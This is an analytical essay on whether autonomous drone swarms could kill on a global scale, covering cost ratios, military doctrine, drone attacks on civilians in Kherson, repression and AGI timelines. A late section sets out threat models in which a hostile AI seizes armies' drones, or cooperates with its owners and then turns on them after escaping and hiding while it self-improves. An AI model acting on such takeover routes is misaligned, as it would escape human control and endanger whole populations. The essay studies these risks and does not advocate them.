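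The problem is worse because the attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose a country has 50 large cities and its enemy has 100,000 drones that cost $500 each. If the defender can't move interceptors between cities in time, it needs 100,000 in every city to match the largest possible attack. At $3,000 each, the interceptors would cost $15 billion in total, 300 times the $50 million cost of the drones and a worse ratio than with the $4 million missiles.

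This calculation is much less discouraging for a global catastrophe than for an attack on one city. To kill a million people across several regions, the attacker would probably have to strike many cities. Sending 100,000 drones to each of the 50 cities at once would take five million drones, and the ratio would fall to 6 to 1. If it attacked the cities one after another instead, defenders would have time to move interceptors and people would know to take shelter. Breaking Defense suggests that mass killing with tiny drones, like hijacking airliners with box cutters, might work only once.

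Shelter may be a more important defence than any weapon. A commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* argued that people could stay indoors until the drones ran out of energy, probably within minutes. If the threat were serious enough for people to prepare, cities could put light coverings over pavements and install fixed defences in crowded places. The commenter admitted that people wouldn't live like this in peacetime, but thought they would adapt quickly under bombardment.

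Choussat expects the drones to remain dangerous for weeks, so that nobody could safely leave home for food or medical care and relief workers couldn't get in. Many residents of Mariupol spent weeks in basements under Russian bombardment in 2022, so Turchin's claim that people can't survive in their basements for more than a few days is too pessimistic as a general rule. But those residents suffered badly, and a city of several million couldn't feed itself for long while its people sheltered in basements. If the drones stayed dangerous for weeks, the number of deaths would depend largely on how fast soldiers could clear safe routes and bring in supplies.

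### Whether the lag is permanent

Turchin argues that defences will always lag behind weapons. Defenders develop a shield in response to a weapon, so there is never a shield against the newest one. He adds that in cybersecurity, defence costs far more than attack, and that missile defence arrived decades after the missiles and still works badly. Medieval fortresses were also expensive, but they stayed useful long enough to be worth building. He expects drone defences to become obsolete too quickly to justify their cost. He also expects states to build drone armies within a few years, before defenders can respond.

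Defences that arrive later can still catch up, however, and an attacker may not be able to build up faster than a defender. Even Ukraine and Russia together would need more than a year to make 20 million drones. In that time, a rival with its own drone industry could use much of that industry to make interceptors.

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) measures it by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. A higher number means that attacking is easier. The result depends on the attacker's goal, so the balance can favour the defender of an air base and the attacker of a city at the same time.

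Garfinkel and Dafoe then ask what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. In their model of a ground invasion, the defender spreads its forces evenly along a front, while the attacker concentrates at a few points. Suppose the front has ten points, neither side can usefully place more than one unit of force at any of them, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it meets. When both sides have equal forces, the model gives these results:

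| Total force on each side | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacking force that breaks through** | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

With one unit each, the attacker sends everything to a single point, where the defender has only a tenth of a unit because it is spread evenly over ten points. The attacker loses 0.2 units and the remaining 0.8 break through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the attacker. As both sides invest more, the attacker therefore benefits at first, because it can exploit gaps, and the defender benefits later, because it can close them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

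They don't expect this pattern in missile defence. In a standard model, the expected number of hits is:

hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose an attacker fires 1,000 missiles and the defender has 1,000 interceptors, one for each missile. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting and every missile that gets through hits its target, 100 missiles hit on average. With 10,000 of each, 1,000 hit. The defender's spending relative to the attacker's is the same, but the damage is ten times greater. A large enough number of interceptors might in theory block every path to the target, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is practical, since the interceptors would get in each other's way.

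Missile defence therefore supports Turchin's view that the lag will last. Cybersecurity, his other modern example, supports it less well, because Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of undiscovered software flaws follows the same pattern as the ground invasion. If software has a limited number of flaws, defenders who search hard enough will eventually find nearly all of them.

Drone swarms fall between these cases. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn, so it is easier to imagine drones than missiles filling the air around whatever they protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, though far from certain, that very large investments would eventually favour the defence. They add that their conclusion matters less if guns or other weapons stop most of the attacking drones.

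Their example is an attack on one target, such as a group of warships around an aircraft carrier. In the invasion model, the investment needed to close every gap grows in proportion to the number of points the defender must hold. Ten points require five units of investment, so 10,000 points would require 5,000. Defences could therefore catch up around ships and bases many years before they caught up in cities, where most people live. Even if the lag is temporary in theory, it could last decades in cities.

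Choussat expects drones to keep their advantage because autonomy removes the weaknesses that current defences rely on. But *Swords and Shields*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, points out that autonomy also helps the defender, and that the threat from swarms is already driving improvements in air defence. An interceptor that finds its own target needs no pilot, so one person could launch thousands of them. Such interceptors also raise fewer moral objections. Russell, who has campaigned for years against weapons that choose human targets, writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that he isn't talking about antimissile systems, because they don't attack people.

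Calcara and colleagues warn against assuming that drones will improve while defences stay the same. They find that current large drones have no general advantage against modern integrated air defences. Their study covers only drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms, so it provides little evidence about swarms of small ones. The warning still applies to Turchin, who assumes ten years of progress in drones' price, range and computing but mostly lists the weaknesses that defences had in 2018.

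Past spending also gives some reason to expect more progress. Calcara and colleagues report that radar research during the Second World War cost $2.5 billion, more than the $2 billion spent on the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union later spent about $30 billion on anti-aircraft missile launchers. States have spent heavily on air defence when they felt threatened, and small drones have only recently begun to threaten most of them.

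Governments could also shorten the lag without defending every city now. The computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver, whose company develops cheap autonomous drones, has urged them to fund research early so that factories can produce anti-drone systems quickly when they are needed. This would cost far less than storing millions of interceptors, but would work only if governments noticed the danger in time to start production.

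Defence's lag behind attack already looks temporary for bases, which cover a limited area and which armies have strong reasons to pay to protect. For populations, Turchin's condition that defence lags behind attack is probably met today. Few cities could stop a very large number of small drones, partly because nobody has attacked a city that way. Rich countries with their own drone industries could probably change this within several years if they saw an enemy building such a force. Poorer countries would have to rely on allies for interceptors. People attacked by their own government would be even worse off, because that government would control the air defences.

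## Whether states would build swarms for use against populations

Turchin's condition about military posture concerns whether a government wants to kill civilians. A government could have the factories to make 20 million drones, and enemies whose cities couldn't stop them, without wanting to do so.

His wording requires a posture that favours swarms "able to kill civilians". Taken literally, this is easy to satisfy, since almost any armed drone can kill a civilian. A stricter and more useful condition is that some government or armed group builds autonomous drones as a strategic weapon against civilians and plans to use them that way. Acquiring many drones isn't enough. Ukraine makes millions a year, but it does not meet the condition if it intends them for Russian soldiers, vehicles and depots.

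Armies use drones against enemy forces on the battlefield. They can also use them strategically, striking or threatening targets far behind the front to wreck an enemy's economy or break its will to fight. Governments can also use drones at home, against people they already rule. The same drone might serve all three purposes, so the size of an order is poor evidence of its purpose. Where an army stores its drones and what its crews practise would be better evidence, but governments keep most of that secret.

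Turchin also lists cyberattacks and command errors among the ways a drone force could kill civilians. Either could cause civilian deaths that the force's owner did not intend, but someone must first have built a very large autonomous force for another reason.

### American plans and rules

The United States publishes a lot about its drone plans. Under President Biden, the Pentagon began Replicator, a programme to greatly increase production of drones and counter-drone systems. A group called DAWG later succeeded it. UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, citing Breaking Defense, says a new task force in Special Operations Command is absorbing DAWG. The Pentagon wants to spend nearly $55 billion on the group, but as of mid-October 2026 Congress had not approved the money.

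The task force is supposed to prepare for a much larger organisation. In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to a summary of the memorandum behind it (Ryan, *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026), the command would have its own staff, budget and buying powers, would support the existing regional commands, and would start by October 2027 if Congress agrees. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) says the command is meant to fix a procurement system that can't keep pace with technology.

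The $55 billion is more than half of what Turchin thought a superpower might pay for a weapon against all of humanity. It would buy about 18 million small attack drones at the Pentagon's target price of $3,000 each. Nobody has proposed spending it that way, and Ryan expects the new command to also handle land and sea vehicles. But with budgets of that size, cost alone probably would not stop a superpower from building an enormous drone force.

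LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone modelled on the Shahed-136, is closer to a strategic weapon because of its range. It costs about $35,000, and the US military announced in December 2025 that it had sent a squadron to the Middle East. Software that let these drones coordinate would make them a swarm, but at that price it would still make very little sense to use them to kill people one at a time rather than to attack radars, depots and bases.

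American rules don't ban autonomous weapons, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a senior review for many of them and aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. In a letter about the directive's revision, ordered in June, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption against the danger of an adversary manipulating the weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops.

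The Pentagon has also changed its doctrine on how commanders choose targets. It approved the new text in April without releasing it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV published the story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine prepares for much more autonomy, but it also has new material on reducing harm to civilians, so it still treats civilian deaths as something to avoid.

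The Pentagon's AI projects don't always follow its policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of these projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Weak oversight makes accidents more likely, but it isn't evidence that anyone plans to attack a population.

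### China, Russia and Ukraine

China says much less in public. Its 2019 defence white paper describes intelligent warfare as on the horizon but doesn't explain how swarms would be used. Kallenborn lists tests by Chinese companies with up to 1,000 drones, and mentions that the head of the Russian drone maker Kronstadt has hinted at secret swarm programmes. These are signs of technical interest, but we can't infer much from them about intended targets.

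Russia and Ukraine have both set up separate drone organisations in the past couple of years, as Ryan notes. Ukraine has also considered sending around 1,000 autonomous drones a night to close Moscow's airports and cut the city off from the rest of the world, according to an editor's introduction in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026). The drones would navigate by camera and attack when they recognised their target. As of late August, Ukraine had not carried out the plan. Such a campaign could easily kill passengers and airport staff, but its purpose would be to stop flights, and people would have chosen the airports in advance.

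No known public doctrine in any of these four countries names a civilian population as a target for drone swarms. This is weak evidence, because the laws of war forbid attacks aimed at civilians, which gives governments good reason to keep any such plan secret. American nuclear guidance published in 2013 also rules out intentionally targeting civilian populations, but a large nuclear attack on military targets could still kill millions. How armies have used drones is better evidence than their doctrine.

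### The drone attacks in Kherson

In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian forces had repeatedly and deliberately attacked civilians with short-range drones since July 2024, along more than 100 kilometres of the right bank of the Dnipro River in Kherson region. Pilots used the drones' cameras to watch people walking, cycling or driving, and then attacked them. They also attacked ambulances. The commission drew on interviews with residents and on videos, many of which had appeared on Russian Telegram channels.

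The commission concluded that these attacks were war crimes, and that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. By then the attacks had killed nearly 150 civilians and injured hundreds. In October 2025 the commission extended its findings to parts of two neighbouring regions. Drones had killed more than 200 civilians and injured about 2,000 in those areas and Kherson combined. The commission also added the crime of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven people from their homes. Russia denies targeting civilians. The commission could not complete its work on Russian allegations about Ukrainian drones, partly because it had no access to the occupied areas.

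The findings are strong evidence that a major military is willing to hunt civilians with drones. A crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack, so the commission was describing an organised campaign rather than a few pilots out of control. The drones' human pilots could see whom they were about to kill, which weakens the hope that pilots would refuse to take part in such attacks.

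Kherson is much weaker evidence about scale. Two hundred deaths is one five-thousandth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. Russia killed roughly three people a week there over about 15 months, even though its army was already using drones in enormous numbers. It needed most of those drones at the front. It could also empty villages without killing most of the people in them, because a few deaths a week made many residents leave. A state that wants to take territory or frighten a population may achieve its aim long before it has killed very many people.

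Russia's long-range attacks are closer to strategic use. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in 2024 for Russian commanders and the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid. Russia has since launched hundreds of one-way attack drones at a time, and many have struck cities and power stations. Russia has shown that it will attack civilians with drones and damage the systems they depend on, but it is not known to have built a mass autonomous force for killing civilians.

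### Whether a swarm would deter an enemy

A government might build a weapon for attacking civilians as a deterrent, even if it hoped never to use it. Kallenborn thinks swarms would be a poor deterrent. A threat works only if the enemy believes the attack would succeed, and he points to the many defences available against drones, from machine guns to microwaves. A research centre at Bard College had counted 537 counter-drone systems, while cities have nothing comparable against nuclear warheads.

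The rough figures from Ukraine support him. If between 0.5% and 20% of drones each killed one person, an attack with a million drones would kill between 5,000 and 200,000 people. The owner couldn't predict where in that range the toll would fall, and an overconfident enemy would assume the low end. The threat might also weaken with time, because a state has to let others know about a deterrent, and an enemy who knew about the swarm could spend years building defences.

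Choussat nevertheless expects weaker states to want such swarms. He thinks the United States and China will develop fully autonomous drones first but gain little from them, because they already have nuclear weapons. The drones might help deter an invasion of Taiwan, make assassinations cheaper, or match a rival's numbers. A state without nuclear weapons could gain much more, since a swarm might let it threaten a superpower's cities without the risk of infecting its own people, as a biological weapon could. He worries that even minor military powers would be tempted.

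Kallenborn and Choussat disagree less than they seem to. Kallenborn compares swarms with nuclear weapons, but many of the states Choussat has in mind can't get nuclear weapons. Such a state might prefer an unreliable deterrent to none. Even 5,000 deaths would be a very heavy loss for an enemy in a limited war.

The 2026 war with Iran is a difficult case for Choussat. Iran had a large and well-known arsenal of one-way attack drones, and the United States went to war with it anyway. The introduction to Gordon reports that Iranian drones and missiles then defeated American defences and caused a massive rise in American casualties in the Middle East. Iran's drones seem to have made the war more harmful to the United States without preventing it, though a swarm that could kill thousands of people in a city might frighten an enemy more.

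Range also limits which states would benefit, because small drones are much better suited to threatening a neighbour than a superpower on another continent. The states most likely to acquire swarms are the few that have a drone industry and a stronger enemy nearby, but no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. One such state might be able to devastate a neighbour's city, but deaths across several regions would require several of these states to go to war, or a much longer-range weapon.

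Kallenborn thinks swarms would be more useful for keeping an enemy out of an area, though this depends heavily on the circumstances. Small drones soon run out of power, and the carriers or charging stations they would need are easy to attack. He also suggests assassination in his study's summary, but is more sceptical in the detailed analysis. The victim would probably notice a swarm coming, and any drone that fell could reveal who had sent it. This would matter less to a government in an open war, or to one killing a dissident at home. Assassination doesn't require millions of drones, and an army trying to close off an area would mostly be aiming at other soldiers.

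### Whether an arms race would produce too many drones

Turchin thinks that states might build far more drones than they need, as they did with nuclear weapons. By his account, the Soviet arsenal was about 100 times larger than it needed to be to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States, because planners expected to lose most of it to an American first strike and to missile defences. If, for example, a tenth of the weapons survived the first strike and a tenth of those got through the defences, planners would need 100 times as many (1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1)).

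The same reasoning applies to drones. A state that wanted 10,000 drones to reach their targets, and expected to lose half in storage and 90% of the rest in flight, would order 200,000. Its rival would then buy more interceptors, giving the first state a reason to order more drones. Turchin worries that somebody might later accidentally use such an oversized force against people it was never meant for.

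However, drones go out of date much faster than warheads. Ryan quotes Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, as saying in September 2026 that better technology sometimes appears before an army has finished buying the previous generation. A sensible government would therefore pay for spare factory capacity instead of storing tens of millions of drones for years. Spare capacity carries no risk of accidental launch, but it would let a government build a force against civilians much faster if it later decided to.

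Turchin's comparison also doesn't explain why a state would choose swarms as a strategic weapon, which is the decision that matters most here. It explains only why an arsenal grows after that choice. Nuclear powers already have a more reliable way to threaten cities. They do have good reasons to race each other in battlefield drones, and such a race could produce very large numbers of them without any plan to attack civilians.

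### Armed groups

Some armed groups have wanted to kill on an enormous scale. Kallenborn mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that hoped to start an apocalyptic war, and RISE, a radical environmental group that sought biological weapons to kill most of humanity. But in 2020 he knew of no armed group that had developed a true swarm. Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul. At 100 drones a month, launching 20 million would take more than 16,000 years.

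Turchin thinks the danger is more likely to come from many small states and terrorist groups than from a single superpower. He suggests that, if there were enough of them, their combined drones could kill almost everybody. If one group acquired 10,000 autonomous drones and 5% of them each killed one person, the attack would kill 500 people. It would take 2,000 such groups to kill a million. Maas and colleagues therefore seem right to doubt that armed groups could cause deaths on a global scale. A group that wanted to kill most of humanity would also have good reason to prefer a contagious disease.

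A state could give a terrorist group far better weapons than the group could make itself. Choussat expects some governments to see indiscriminate drones as a cheap way to arm terrorist proxies. If 20% of the 10,000 drones succeeded, the attack would kill 2,000 people, which is not far below the toll of September 11, 2001. The number of drones would depend more on the sponsor's military posture than on the group's, because the sponsor would decide how many to build and give away.

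### Repression at home

A government that used drones against its own people would not face the problems that distance and air defences pose for an invader. It would also need far fewer people to cooperate than if it relied on soldiers.

Leaders have often failed because soldiers would not obey them. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They describe three ways this could happen: a leader could openly make military AI loyal to himself, somebody could build secret loyalties into it, or a small group could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems.

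Their argument is about seizing power, and parts of it assume AI far more capable than the software in today's drones. But cruder weapons could already reduce the number of people needed for mass killing. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that around 200,000 people took part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. Suppose instead that each crew of six people launched 100 autonomous drones a day and that one drone in 20 killed somebody. Each crew would kill 500 people in 100 days, so 1,000 crews, or 6,000 people, could kill half a million.

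They would also use up ten million drones, which would cost $5 billion at $500 each. A poor government couldn't afford that, and a richer one would need many more people to make and transport the drones. Some of those people might refuse, but refusing is harder for someone who packs crates without knowing their destination than for a soldier ordered to shoot a crowd.

Judging by Kherson, a repressive government would probably not need to kill nearly so many people. If people believed that a drone could find anyone who joined a protest, most might stay at home. That would be a terrible use of the technology, but the death toll could be fairly low. Repression would become a global danger only if several governments used drones for mass killing, or if one regime used them to keep permanent control over much of the world.

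### Anthropic and the Department of War

The companies that supply military AI can also refuse to cooperate. In early 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and it responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of defence work.

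Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine were vital to defending democracies, and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He objected to using current AI in fully autonomous weapons because he considered it too unreliable. The department has not claimed a right to attack civilians. Its dispute with Anthropic was over whether the supplier or the government should set the limits.

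The government has since strengthened its position. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars AI companies from withdrawing models the military already uses, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. A US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic by the start of October, C4ISRNET reported. Congress could still set its own limits, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covers one attempt from July.

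Other companies that might refuse now know the possible consequences. Even if every leading AI company refused, that would probably not stop a government from building drones that hunt people, because the software that recognises a person and steers a small drone towards them is far simpler than Claude.

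## What AGI timelines change

Drones that hunt people need only simple software, so armies could have a great many of them well before anyone builds AGI. Turchin's first condition is that superintelligence, and even human-level AI, arrive at least several years after engineers have shrunk the kind of AI that drives a car to fit on a drone. In 2018 such systems used about 500 watts and weighed kilograms, and he expected a single-chip version to take at least another five to ten years. Drones that recognise and follow targets with onboard computers now fly in Ukraine, so he was roughly right about the narrow AI. Whether the condition holds depends mostly on when AGI arrives.

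### Why AGI would matter to drones

AGI might make drones irrelevant, because a hostile superintelligence could have much better ways to kill people and a friendly one could stop anyone from building or launching a huge swarm. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, call superintelligence our best chance of avoiding the dangers of advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology, because it could supposedly predict events and control much of what happens. A superintelligence that could find hidden laboratories could presumably also find drone factories.

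AGI might leave drones as deadly as before and change only what people blame for the deaths. If an AI seized an army's drones and killed ten million people with them, most people would call it an AI catastrophe rather than a drone catastrophe. But some precautions against drone attacks, such as smaller stockpiles, might still have reduced the death toll.

Drones would become irrelevant only if AI far exceeded human ability. AI that matched people at cognitive work would not immediately give anyone new weapons, and a government that owned such an AI would still have its drones and its reasons for using them. Turchin refers to AGI in his summary, but the objection he is answering is about superintelligence, and the two could arrive years apart. If AGI came in 2030 and superintelligence in 2040, people could still cause a catastrophe with swarms in the decade between.

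### How long the gap might be

Choussat writes that ordinary engineering and mass production will eventually make swarms of thousands or even millions of killer drones available to everyone, whether that takes "5, 10, or 15 years". He mentions these timings in passing, not as a forecast, but they give us 2031, 2036 and 2041 as dates to work with.

Forecasts of AGI disagree partly because forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median date was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Under the survey's demanding definition, AI must outperform experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a South Korean article on how to score such predictions.

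Anthony (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus a different question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Their median answer was June 2033 in the autumn of 2025 and October 2032 in July 2026. Another copy of the site's question list, of uncertain date, gives November 2030. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market on the same question, lists the criteria. Among other things, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to tell it from a person. A system might pass this test and still be unable to replace most professionals cheaply.

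The newest forecasts are much earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is not the same as AGI, but such a system could bring AGI sooner. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, that experts say superintelligence may come as soon as next year.

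Subtracting the year of cheap swarms from the year of each AI milestone gives the length of the gap. A negative number means that the AI comes first:

| Cheap swarms arrive in | AI researcher in 2027 | General AI in 2030 | General AI in 2032 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2031** | −4 years | −1 year | 1 year | 19 years |
| **2036** | −9 years | −6 years | −4 years | 14 years |
| **2041** | −14 years | −11 years | −9 years | 9 years |

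The same calculation gave a much longer gap of 37 years when Turchin was writing. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that AI able to run autonomous military drones could appear as early as 2024, and they relied on a survey of researchers that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061.

Recent AI progress favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, even though superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical questions. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to expect AGI before 2050, but we can't infer from an error over 18 months whether the panel's date is wrong by five years or by 20.

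The forecast for 2027 has weaknesses too. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. They rely heavily on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A gap of ten years or more now looks unlikely, but a gap of a few years is still quite possible.

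Drones would also lag behind AGI by less than the negative numbers imply, because Choussat's dates assume ordinary progress. For example, cheap swarms might take until 2041 at the ordinary pace. If AGI arrived in 2032 and made engineering three times as fast, the remaining nine years of work would take three, and the swarms would appear in 2035.

A positive gap helps an attacker only if it is long enough to build the drones. If one drone in 20 killed somebody, a state that could make 20 million autonomous drones a year would need one year to make enough for a million deaths. Extinction would take far longer. If output started at 20 million a year and doubled every year, the total would pass ten billion in the ninth year, which would be enough if every drone killed somebody. At one death per 20 drones, factories would have to make 200 billion, which would take about 14 years. Of the dates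 in the table, only 2050 leaves that much time, and only if cheap swarms arrive by 2036.

### Automated design and manufacturing

AGI could make swarms more dangerous by making them cheaper and faster to build. Turchin lists several changes that would lower the price of drones. Robots could run factories that take in raw materials and make every part on site. Machines could print engines, or etch tiny mechanical parts the way chipmakers etch circuits. Software could do more of the design work, and robot factories could help build more factories.

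He expects narrow AI to bring about all of these changes, which creates some tension between his conditions. AGI has to come late, but narrow AI has to become good enough to run much of a country's industry. The longer AI progress stalls, the longer drones are likely to stay expensive.

Automated design would probably help small buyers more than large ones. Suppose it costs $100 million to design and test a drone. A large state that bought 20 million of them would spend $5 per drone on this work, or 1% of the price of a $500 drone, so automating it would save very little. A group that bought only 10,000 would spend $10,000 per drone, but only $100 if AI cut the total to $1 million. AI could therefore weaken the objection that terrorists have too few engineers, although they would still have to test the drones in secret.

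For a large state, factories that help build other factories would matter more. If output started at the same rate of 20 million a year but doubled every three months, the total would pass ten billion in under three years instead of nine. Nobody has shown that AI could make industry grow that fast. New factories need land, electricity, machine tools, metals and batteries, and opening a mine takes years even with excellent plans. But even much slower growth could give one state an enormous lead over its rivals.

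AI might make other weapons dangerous sooner than drones. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers eight weapons technologies that very powerful AI could improve. He classes biological weapons and cyberattacks as near-term dangers, because AI can help with them mainly through software and they spread easily. He puts autonomous drones in an intermediate group, together with automated command and faster weapons research. He describes his scores for different scenarios as initial judgements, so the ranking is only weak evidence, but the reasoning seems right because an AI can copy malware at almost no cost, while somebody has to manufacture every drone.

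Defenders would benefit from the same factories. A critic commenting on *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* accepted that drones might improve, but pointed out that defensive drones could improve at the same time. If automation cut all prices to a tenth, an interceptor would still cost about six times as much as a small attack drone, so the attacker's financial advantage would not grow.

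Equal progress in attack and defense could still increase the number of deaths, because both sides could afford ten times as many weapons. If 10% of attacking drones got through, one million would get through in an attack by ten million, compared with 100,000 in an attack by one million. Defenders would be better off only if they could close enough of the gaps in their coverage.

Unequal progress is more worrying. Suppose two countries start with equal drone output, and one doubles its output every three months while the other doubles once a year. After two years, the first country's output has grown 256-fold and the second's fourfold, so the first produces 64 times as many drones. The argument that defence gains too holds only if the defender has similar AI and factories. If one state reached AGI well before the others, that condition could fail for as long as its lead lasted.

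### Taking control of a robotic army

A hostile AI would need some way to use force. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky assume that a superintelligence could create its own weapons, for example by working out how proteins fold. Turchin replies that a less capable AI might not have time for this and would use the robots that armies had already built. Even a computer virus with narrow AI might be enough, because the drones would already be able to find and kill people and the virus would only have to remove the limits on whom they attacked.

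He concludes that a standing robotic army reduces the intelligence needed to kill everyone, so the risks from drones and from advanced AI begin to merge. He adds that a drone catastrophe might come first because it is technically simpler, and might even prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI with worldwide aims, even benevolent ones, would gain from having an army that could defeat its rivals. These rivals, including governments, its own creators and other AIs, could otherwise stop it. The argument rests mainly on a historical analogy with Christianity and communism, which both promised to improve people's lives and both produced empires that fought wars. The incentive is plausible, but we can't infer from the analogy how likely a real AI system is to act on it.

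They also argue that an AI might not have to hack anything. An AI that cooperated with its owners would have their help, while one that escaped would have to hide from them as it improved itself. The owners most interested in power would probably be armies, which might willingly hand over control of weapons, and the AI could turn against them after it had won. Armies are already giving software a larger part in planning and choosing targets, so this route seems more realistic than a virus that takes over the world's drones by itself.

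A person could use an AI in the same way, for instance to gain sole control of an army before a coup. The drones would obey whoever controlled them, so this could happen without any malfunction.

A worldwide takeover would be difficult, partly because countries keep separate command systems. Military equipment is also generally harder to reach and better protected than civilian equipment, according to Bogosian's 2017 Effective Altruism Forum post defending autonomous weapons. If ten countries each had a large drone force, and an AI had an independent 30% chance of taking over each one, it would have a 97% chance of taking over at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰) but only about a six-in-a-million chance of taking over all ten (0.3¹⁰).

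Different militaries' systems are probably not fully independent of one another. Ukraine and Russia both buy Chinese components, and a flaw in shared chips or software could expose several forces at once. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a virus that adapts to many kinds of hardware. They note that people could switch off vulnerable machines if such viruses appeared gradually, but not if a surprise attack hit all the machines together.

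Choussat says that an armed FPV drone usually flies for only about 15 minutes. At 60 kilometres an hour it would cover 15 kilometres, so a hijacked drone would mainly threaten people near the depot or the front. A drone in a crate can't threaten anybody until a person unpacks and prepares it. An autonomous drone that ignores radio signals is hard to hijack in flight, but if somebody corrupted its software before launch, nobody could call it back.

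The need for resupply limits how long an attack could last. Turchin imagines a program that repeatedly finds and kills humans, but a one-way drone can attack only once. After using up the arsenal, the AI would need workers to make, load and transport more drones. The size of the hijacked stockpile therefore roughly limits the number of deaths, unless the AI also controls the factories and transport.

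For now, these obstacles make extinction through a hijacked drone army very unlikely. They offer less protection if one country loses control of its force, which might then kill a very large number of people in and around that country. The obstacles would also weaken if armies automated their depots and factories. Robots that maintain and supply other robots would save money in peacetime, but human workers could no longer stop an attack by refusing to help.

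### Whether autonomous weapons are a distraction

Bogosian argued in a post that people worried about AI should not spend effort on stopping autonomous weapons. He had served in a field artillery unit and disclosed that he had just begun work on a research proposal for the Army Research Office. Turchin cites the post for the view that the weapons distract people from superintelligence. Bogosian does not put it in those terms, but several of his arguments support the same conclusion.

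His most relevant argument is that taking away armies' autonomous weapons would hardly slow down a superintelligence, because it would have many other tools, such as manipulating people, hacking, biotechnology and building its own robots. He adds that a machine able to replace soldiers would reason roughly as well as they do, and would probably be just as suspicious of strange and unlawful orders.

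Both points depend on very capable AI. Removing one weapon may be pointless against an AI that can invent ten others, but it could matter a lot against an AI only slightly more capable than people, or against a human who has stolen control of an army. The cheapest drones would have just enough software to recognise a person and fly towards them, without the general reasoning needed to question an order.

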